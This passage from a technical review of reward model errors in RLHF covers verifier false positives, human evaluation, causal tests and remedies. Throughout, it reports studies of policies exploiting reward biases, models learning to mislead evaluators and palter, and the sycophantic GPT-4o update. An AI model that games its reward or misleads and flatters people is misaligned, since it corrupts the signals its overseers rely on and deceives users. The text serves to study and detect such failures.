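| Systematic error that the policy cannot exploit | Rates may stay roughly constant | Little effect, or a gradual loss |

Large changes in the false positive rate are easy to detect. With 200 wrong outputs and a rate of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a rise to 50% would be obvious.

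Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, is a poor substitute for the false positive rate. If a verifier always accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, its precision is 69% when a fifth of the outputs are right and 97% when four fifths are. Plesner and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the unit tests with AI judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. The smaller judge had lower precision, but each judge scored only the outputs of its own policy, so the experiment cannot show how much of that difference came from the judges.

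A verifier's false positive rate can rise without exploitation, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong outputs from weak models and 83% from strong ones, although none of the models had trained against it. The laboratory therefore needs a comparison policy of similar ability that never trained on the verifier's rewards. If the verifier accepts a much larger share of the trained policy's wrong outputs than of the comparison policy's, exploitation is a better explanation than ability.

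A steady error rate doesn't prove that the errors are random either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete unit tests consistently accepted certain wrong programs. Training rewards were inflated, but false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems barely changed. They also note that researchers have seen verifiers lose accuracy during training mainly when the verifier was a learned model or the policy graded itself. For programs that check answers against a reference, this loss of accuracy is still a hypothesis outside experiments with planted errors.

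### From verifiers to reward models

A trained reward model has no random error in Egashira and colleagues' sense, because its score for a given output is fixed. Flipping labels before training a reward model therefore differs from flipping verdicts while the policy trains, which produces new errors at every step. Flipped labels can leave a fixed error that the policy can exploit as reliably as a reward for "python".

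Even if a comparison policy confirms that the trained policy is exploiting an error in the reward model, that error could be either noise or misspecification. The laboratory would still have to retrain the reward model on fresh labels to find out which.

Some errors in a reward model may still act like random ones, if they are scattered across outputs in no pattern the policy can learn. El Mansouri and colleagues treated the errors of existing reward models as random flips, estimated the flip rates from labelled examples and corrected for them. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. This is only weak evidence that the errors were random, because the correction also strengthens the training signal, which could raise accuracy even if they were not.

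Learned verifiers do make exploitable errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an AI judge tended to accept stock phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Policies also exploited most of the biases that researchers planted in judges for rubric-based training. The damage could be worse with a reward model that gives graded scores. A verifier that outputs 0 or 1 stops distinguishing between outputs once it accepts them all, but a graded score may keep rising as the policy exaggerates the rewarded feature.

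Before training on a reward model, a laboratory could use a trusted scorer on a sample of outputs to estimate a feature's frequency and conditional advantage. The most worrying feature would be a common one that the reward model overrates and that usually accompanies bad answers. But the laboratory has to know which features to check, and "python" would not have been an obvious candidate for an arithmetic task.

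## Do people agree with the optimized reward? Held-out human evaluation

When every available reward model may share an error, a laboratory can ask people. It takes outputs from the trained policy, shows them to people whose judgements played no part in training, and checks whether they prefer what the reward model prefers. The choice of people decides which error the check can find. Let P be the proxy reward of an output, H the average verdict of the kind of rater who supplied the labels, I the verdict of a better informed judge and T the target reward. On a common scale,

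P − T = (P − H) + (H − I) + (I − T).

Fresh raters from the original pool, with the same instructions and time limit, reveal P − H, the reward model's failure to predict such raters' judgments. Careless labels, coverage error or an overly simple model could each cause that failure. Judges with more time, knowledge or information can also reveal H − I, a fault in the labels themselves. But if only these informed judges see the outputs and they dislike them, the problem could be either P − H or H − I, so a laboratory needs both panels to judge the same outputs.

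| Original raters | Informed judges | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | None that either panel can see |
| Disapprove | Disapprove | The reward model fails to predict its raters |
| Approve | Disapprove | The labels reward the wrong thing |
| Disapprove | Approve | The reward model departs from its raters, who may themselves be mistaken |

### When raters reject what the reward model prefers

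*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early case of overoptimization in language models. The researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths to test how far they could optimize against an early version of their reward model. Labellers from the original pool then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by the people who posted. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the learned reward kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, until the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

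The judges were the same kind of people who supplied the labels, so the failure lies mainly in P − H. Stiennon and colleagues point to the reward model's limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons, which covered a narrow range of summaries. This explanation fits coverage error well. Independent noise with light tails would have slowed the improvement without reversing it.

They had also tried to keep H close to I. In an earlier project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Given this level of agreement, it is hard to attribute the decline to the labels.

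### When raters approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the opposite pattern, in which people approved of the outputs more often but the outputs were no better. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

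The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The gold standard was much stricter. Several annotators without a time limit had determined the correct answers for the reading task, and each programming problem had 34 unit tests on average.

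The study used 35 evaluators for reading and 10 students for programming. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each one came from the model before or after training. The outputs were about as correct after training as before, but the evaluators judged them differently.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
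| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in no less effort with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

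Raters are in effect verifiers, and training the model raised their false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%. If 40% of programs were correct both before and after training, and raters always accepted 80% of the correct ones, this rise alone would lift approval from 50% to 61%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but not check it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of it, and GPT-4o judged that roughly 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

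Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setting it had ended near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether the remaining mistakes would fool people more often.

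In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the design. They note that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and say they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. That fairly describes some labelling work, but withholding the passage makes the experiment a study of a reward that cannot detect correctness, so its effect sizes are a poor guide to RLHF in general. The critique does not change the finding that evaluators who had the passage approved more wrong answers. A laboratory that relied on such evaluators would have recorded an improvement.

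*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. In a shopping task, the model also made more unverified claims and paltered more often, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed a test by fresh users. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

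The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No pre-release evaluation measured it either. OpenAI had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease, and it released the model. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24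 hours.

The users in the A/B test were new, but they were the same kind of judge as the users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had supplied the reward. If such users like flattery in the moment, their approval confirms that the reward predicts their judgments, without measuring H − I. The testers instead applied OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, and theirs was the only correct signal.

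This is still a single episode, reported without figures by the company responsible. Because several changes were released together, the report doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and how much from the weaker primary signal.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. The April account also describes changing the reward itself to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

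### Which outputs to compare

A reward model that agrees with people about the starting model's outputs may not agree with them about the trained policy's. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from their supervised models but only about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. Their reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the pairs from that policy. The evaluation therefore has to use the optimized policy's outputs.

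It also has to compare outputs for the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the top-scoring answer recovered 21% of the possible gain, where

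recovery = (quality of the chosen answer − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality).

The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because most of the variation is between prompts (74% in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels). The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the total. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both depend on that choice.

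Easy comparisons make a judge look better than it is in the same way. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. A small pilot drew all four answers from one model, which is closer to ordinary best-of-n. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%, a very uncertain figure because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

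Part of the weakness came from the scoring format. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs tied. Asking it directly which of two answers was better raised recovery from 21% to 61% on matched pairs. However, direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget. These results concern AI judges and a single round of selection, but the arithmetic applies equally to a human panel that rates outputs one at a time.

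### How many comparisons

Suppose raters choose between the trained policy's output and the starting model's, and the laboratory wants to distinguish a true win rate p₁ from an even split, p₀ = 0.5. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The number of independent comparisons needed is

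n = (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For p₁ = 0.55 this gives (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.05², or roughly 780. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

The test needs more comparisons when raters are careless. If a quarter of verdicts flip at random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 55%, and the laboratory needs 780 comparisons instead of 190.

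Testing whether informed judges differ from the original raters takes even more comparisons. If the two panels judge different pairs, each must make about 1,560 comparisons to distinguish a 50% win rate from a 55% one. They need fewer if they judge the same pairs and usually agree. Verdicts on the same prompt are also not independent, so Landesberg calculates uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

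By this standard, some of the evidence above is weak. With 250 questions per model, the standard error of a difference in approval is about 4.5 points if we ignore that both models answered the same questions. The six-point rise in the first row of Wen and colleagues' results could therefore be chance. The false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points in all three settings, which is much harder to explain by chance.

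### Who checks the judges?

No panel measures I − T, because experts have their own habits and people with different values may never converge on one answer. Even when comparing short summaries, the researchers who set the standard disagreed with one another on about a quarter of pairs.

Adding raters to the panel improves accuracy only up to a point. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, based on 5.5 ratings on average, was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters with the same individual accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. People evidently make mistakes on the same sentences, much as AI judges do.

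One reply to this objection is to collect ratings after the outcome is known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on a language model's judgements. The model rated conversations as soon as they ended for one version, and for the other only after it was given a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television had the resolution the customer needed. 200 people then shopped with one of the two versions and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

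| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the assistants were indistinguishable, but ratings by the same people a few minutes later differed by a full point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this matters outside the laboratory. Users gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up to conversations in which an AI assistant might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was lower where there were signs that their values or actions had actually been distorted, which often included expressions of regret. A shop with a stated requirement is an easier case than medical or career advice, whose results may take years to appear and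 have many other causes.

Evaluators can also divide the judgement into parts that raters can check. Jain and colleagues used single sentences because they are easier to label reliably than whole responses. Tasks with known answers also let a laboratory measure its raters' false positive rate before and after training the model, as Wen and colleagues did. But a response can fail as a whole even if every part passes. Paltering, which misleads through true statements, would pass a sentence-by-sentence check.

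Judges can also work with an AI assistant, though the kind of help matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time. They kept its verdict where it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3%. Showing its reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice.

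A larger study found that assisting raters can remove the corrections that make them useful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Majorities of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time, close to Claude Sonnet's 65.3%, but the raters and the model made different mistakes. Picking the correct judgement whenever either was right would have given 78.0% accuracy.

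In one form of assistance, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In another, Gemini broke the task into subtasks and suggested answers that raters could edit. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on questions that the model alone got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the change.

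If the assistant that helps raters favors the same wrong answers as the reward model, it would pass that preference on to them, and their agreement with the reward model would look like independent confirmation. The held-out evaluation could then miss the errors it is supposed to find. A laboratory can test for this by giving some raters no assistance and comparing how often each group catches the assistant's mistakes.

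## Which features drive the score? Causal tests of reward models

A panel of people can find that a reward model overrates certain outputs without finding out why. The outputs may be long, flattering and full of lists, and any of these features could have caused the high scores. Until a laboratory knows which one did, it cannot check whether the raters also rewarded that feature or the reward model learned it by accident.

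Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can misstate the effect of length when length is correlated with correctness. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a bonus of 0.1 for any long answer. The test set has 50 long answers, 40 of them correct, and 50 short ones, 20 of them correct. Long answers then average 1.7 points and short ones 0.8. The difference is 0.9, but making a short answer long without changing its correctness would add only 0.1. The other 0.8 arises because the long answers in this test set are correct more often.

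The same comparison can hide a real bias. If only 20 of the long answers and 40 of the short ones were correct, and the bonus for length were 0.8, both groups would average 1.6 and length would seem to have no effect on the score.

A larger test set would not help in either case. An intervention would: take one answer, change its length, hold everything else fixed and score it again. If Y(1) is a response with the feature and Y(0) is an otherwise identical response without it, the average effect of the feature on reward model R is

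E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is the prompt. This gives 0.1 in the first example and 0.8 in the second.

A feature's measured effect can depend on which responses are changed. If extra length stops raising the score beyond a certain point, lengthening short answers might add 1 point on average, while shortening long ones lowers the score by only 0.2. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 0.6. But if the policy starts out writing short answers and could learn to pad them, the 1-point figure is more useful for judging that risk.

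### Rewriting every response twice

No otherwise identical response exists, so *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instructs GPT-4o to write one by changing only a single feature of the original. GPT-4o also makes changes it was not asked to make, such as correcting typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the effect of those changes too.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o removes the feature from a response that has it, then puts it back. For a response that lacks the feature, GPT-4o adds it, then removes it. The method compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Both rewrites have passed through GPT-4o, so both have lost the original's typos. The estimated effect is the average difference over all responses.

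Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When it restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore make the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both got worse as they added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

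Reber and colleagues then examined several highly ranked reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of how people have measured it. One of the models was designed to correct biases in another, including a bias towards length. It improved less than it had seemed to, by the double-rewrite estimate, and may have begun to penalize complexity.

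The method costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that GPT-4o's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this. But if GPT-4o adds headings when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the headings will not cancel out, and their effect will be counted as an effect of length. The second is that the effect of the unwanted changes on the score does not depend on the feature under study. If a reward model gave longer answers higher scores only when the writing was sloppy, the double rewrite would miss this, because it compares only polished versions.

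### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

A reward model can predict preferences very well while relying on the wrong features. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. For each task, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

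| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

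The learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful policies than for the successful ones, so the reward model was at fault, not the reinforcement learning.

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both values fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, arm speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

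Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position does matter and the reward model had learned the wrong relation to it. A causal test limited to the training examples would also have missed this error, because moving the spoon towards the mouth from the front correctly raised the score. To catch the error, the test has to include the positions that the policy reaches during optimization.

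Noisy labels made these problems worse. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect rater, including one who picked the wrong option 10% of the time. The reward models stayed accurate on new comparisons while the policies trained on them got worse, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Label noise can therefore make a reward model depend on the wrong features, which a lab might mistake for rater bias.

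More data did not always help either. For scratching, the policies still failed after the researchers enlarged the dataset and the reward model, removed irrelevant inputs and used perfect labels. The policies improved greatly once the reward model received an extra input recording whether a scratch had occurred. The other inputs already contained all the information needed to work this out, but the reward model had not learned to combine it.

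### Training against irrelevant features

A laboratory can also train a reward model on altered responses, so that it learns which changes should affect the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that determine a response's quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites responses to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

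Crome also needs pairs that differ only in ways that should not matter. Asking a language model for a paraphrase is risky, because a change of style may alter the content. Srivastava and colleagues instead attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. If two answers about volcanoes, one long and one short, respond to a question about tax, neither is any use, so the pair gets a tie label. The loss for a tie is

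−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a difference of one point and 1.13 for two. The reward model therefore loses by giving the longer answer a bonus, even though nobody told it that length was a problem.

They measured robustness with reWordBench, which alters pairs from the RewardBench test set without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. In one set of runs, a standard reward model's accuracy fell 20.6 points, from 80.6% on the original pairs to 60.0% on the altered ones. Crome's fell 17.3 points, from 85.2% to 67.9%. Crome was more accurate on both sets, but it still lost accuracy to changes that should not matter.

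Best-of-n results suggest a similarly steady advantage. At n = 4, GPT-4 preferred the response chosen by Crome in 28% of cases and the one chosen by the standard model in 14%. At n = 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties at every n, so the gap grew because ties became less common. Srivastava and colleagues instead take the growing gap as a sign of robustness to rare flaws.

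If the designers can name the irrelevant feature, they can penalize the reward model for scores that vary with it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group responses by a feature such as length and add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups. To test this, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, there were 92.7% of test prompts on which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. The penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, or to 19.8% when they applied it to preferred and rejected answers separately.

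A reward model's scores can correlate with a feature that does not affect them. In the first example above, a reward model with no length bonus would still give long answers 0.8 points more on average, because more of them are correct. Making the two averages equal would require an unjustified deduction of 0.8 points from long answers. Penalizing dependence on length separately among preferred and rejected answers reduces this problem, because it allows preferred answers to be longer overall. This version can still reduce accuracy. In a test on film reviews with a planted link between topic and sentiment, it cut the measured bias for reviews that mentioned acting from 20.9 to 7.7, but accuracy on those reviews fell from 72% to 61%.

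*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name features. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second predictor estimates the preference from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those estimates fail. In one test, a planted opening phrase accompanied 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. Accuracy on the main dialogue test sets fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard model. It is not obvious why the method works, because the phrase looked just like a real sign of quality during training.

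| Method | What someone must name | Measure of sensitivity | Standard reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers and ties (Crome) | Attributes that matter | Accuracy lost when test pairs are reworded | 20.6 points | 17.3 points |
| Independence penalty | The irrelevant feature | Prompts on which every response has the planted phrase | 92.7% | 19.8% |
| Split representation | Nothing | Accuracy lost to a planted opening phrase | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |

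The two large reductions come from tests with a single planted phrase, and the small one comes from a test with many kinds of change, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does suggest that removing one known bias is much easier than making a reward model robust in general.

### Equal bonuses with unequal effects

A policy may exploit one feature far more than another even when both raise the score by the same amount. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied rubric-based training, in which an AI judge scores each output against written criteria. They used a second judge to detect a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward whenever that feature appeared. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a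 small language model, with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

A causal test would have given the same result, 0.5, in all eight settings. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them, starting at very different times. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step when two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature. In the other two settings, the policy never adopted blessings when following instructions or the set format when answering health questions, probably because it rarely produced either there.

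| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

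The odds ratio compares the odds that a successful output has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful outputs. Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner, probably because training on the real task already favoured those features, so the policy produced them often enough to find the bonus. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, but six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

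Self-praise took longest to appear in both tasks but did the most damage in both. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The set format spread slowly even after the policy had found it. Qwen3-4B used that format only 66% of the time when prompted to, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

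### Looking for biases that nobody listed

All these tests start with a feature proposed by a person or a language model, so they could easily miss one as unexpected as the "python" trigger. One way to find such features is to look at what the policy has learned to do.

The last column of the table above comes from an AI agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built. It receives the prompts, criteria, outputs and total scores from each stage of training, but is not told which bias the researchers planted. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a feature that may have spread, counts how often that feature occurs and narrows down when the increase began. With the better of two underlying models, the agent found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the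 exploitation in three of the six runs.

Every run in that comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, while real judges have several at once. In 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma proposed another kind of detector based on stress tests of the evaluator. According to Wang, Hao and colleagues, it covers DPO and systems other than language models, which leaves rubric-based rewards largely unexamined.

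The agent's evidence is also a correlation. Outputs change in many ways during training, and a feature may spread because it accompanies better work. To test whether self-praise itself raises the score, a laboratory can remove it from outputs produced late in training, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the score falls. If it tests 100 features that have no effect, about five will appear to have one at the usual 5% significance level, so it should confirm each finding on new prompts.

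### Stable and accidental effects

A causal test on one reward model shows what that model rewards, but not whether another model trained on new labels would reward it too. Scoring more responses only makes the result for that one model more precise. To find out whether the result holds for other models, the laboratory has to retrain several copies on fresh labels and repeat the test on each.

Suppose it does this with five copies and measures the effects of length and of lists in the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model.

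| Feature | Effect in each copy | Average | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42, 0.38, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Lists | 0.50, −0.40, 0.10, −0.30, 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.44 to 0.48 |

The five copies show that the effect of length is stable and that most of the effect of lists in the first copy was chance. Testing only the first copy would have made lists look like the bigger problem. The interval for lists is wide, so they could still have a stable effect of nearly half a point in either direction. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either way would take more than 50 copies, which few laboratories could afford.

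The copies can all score the same rewritten responses, so the extra work is in labeling and training. But any flaw in the rewriting then affects every copy equally and looks like a stable bias. If every lengthened answer also gained headings, and all five reward models gave higher scores to answers with headings, the test would wrongly attribute the effect of the headings to length. A second set of rewrites, from a different language model or from people, would help reveal such flaws.

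A stable effect is not necessarily a mistake either. In the prompts that Wang, Zhao and colleagues used to study sycophancy, the user suggests the correct answer but says they are unsure. "Yes, you are right" is then true, and a reward model that scores it higher may be working as intended. Length effects are just as ambiguous, because an instruction to lengthen an answer might produce repetition, useful detail or polite filler. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly determines which feature they are testing.

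Showing the rewritten pairs to people helps locate the source of an effect. Suppose raters from the original pool choose the longer version 55% of the time. This is an effect of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, half of the 0.40 measured in the reward models. The raters' preference can explain that half. The rest must have entered between the labels and the score, perhaps because long answers in the training pairs were also better in other ways. If informed judges choose the longer version only 45% of the time, the raters' preference is a fault in the labels. If the judges also choose it 55% of the time, the extra length is probably worth something, and a reward model with no length effect would be wrong.

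## Which remedies fit which cause

Collecting more labels, the usual response to a faulty reward model, can waste a lot of money if a shortage of labels isn't the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Curation helped much more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the curated data, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human annotation cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so 12 million labels would cost $1.2 million to $8.4 million.

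### Noise: more pairs or cleaner labels

The most obvious remedy for careless labels is to ask several raters about the same pair. If each rater mislabels 25% of pairs at random, the majority vote of three raters is wrong on 15.6% of pairs, and that of five is wrong on 10.4%. But a lab could use those extra labels on new pairs instead.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that preference training can tolerate randomly flipped labels if the dataset is large enough. Their condition implies that the number of pairs must grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of flipped labels. If 25% of labels are flipped, training needs four times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. Taking the majority of three labels per pair lowers the share to 15.6%, so training needs only 2.1 times as many pairs, but 6.3 times as many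 labels. It is therefore better to label new pairs than to relabel old ones, unless pairs are expensive to produce. Repeated labels are still useful in a test set and for measuring how noisy the raters are. The proof treats preferred and rejected examples as two clusters, and it requires far more data when the clusters are hard to tell apart.

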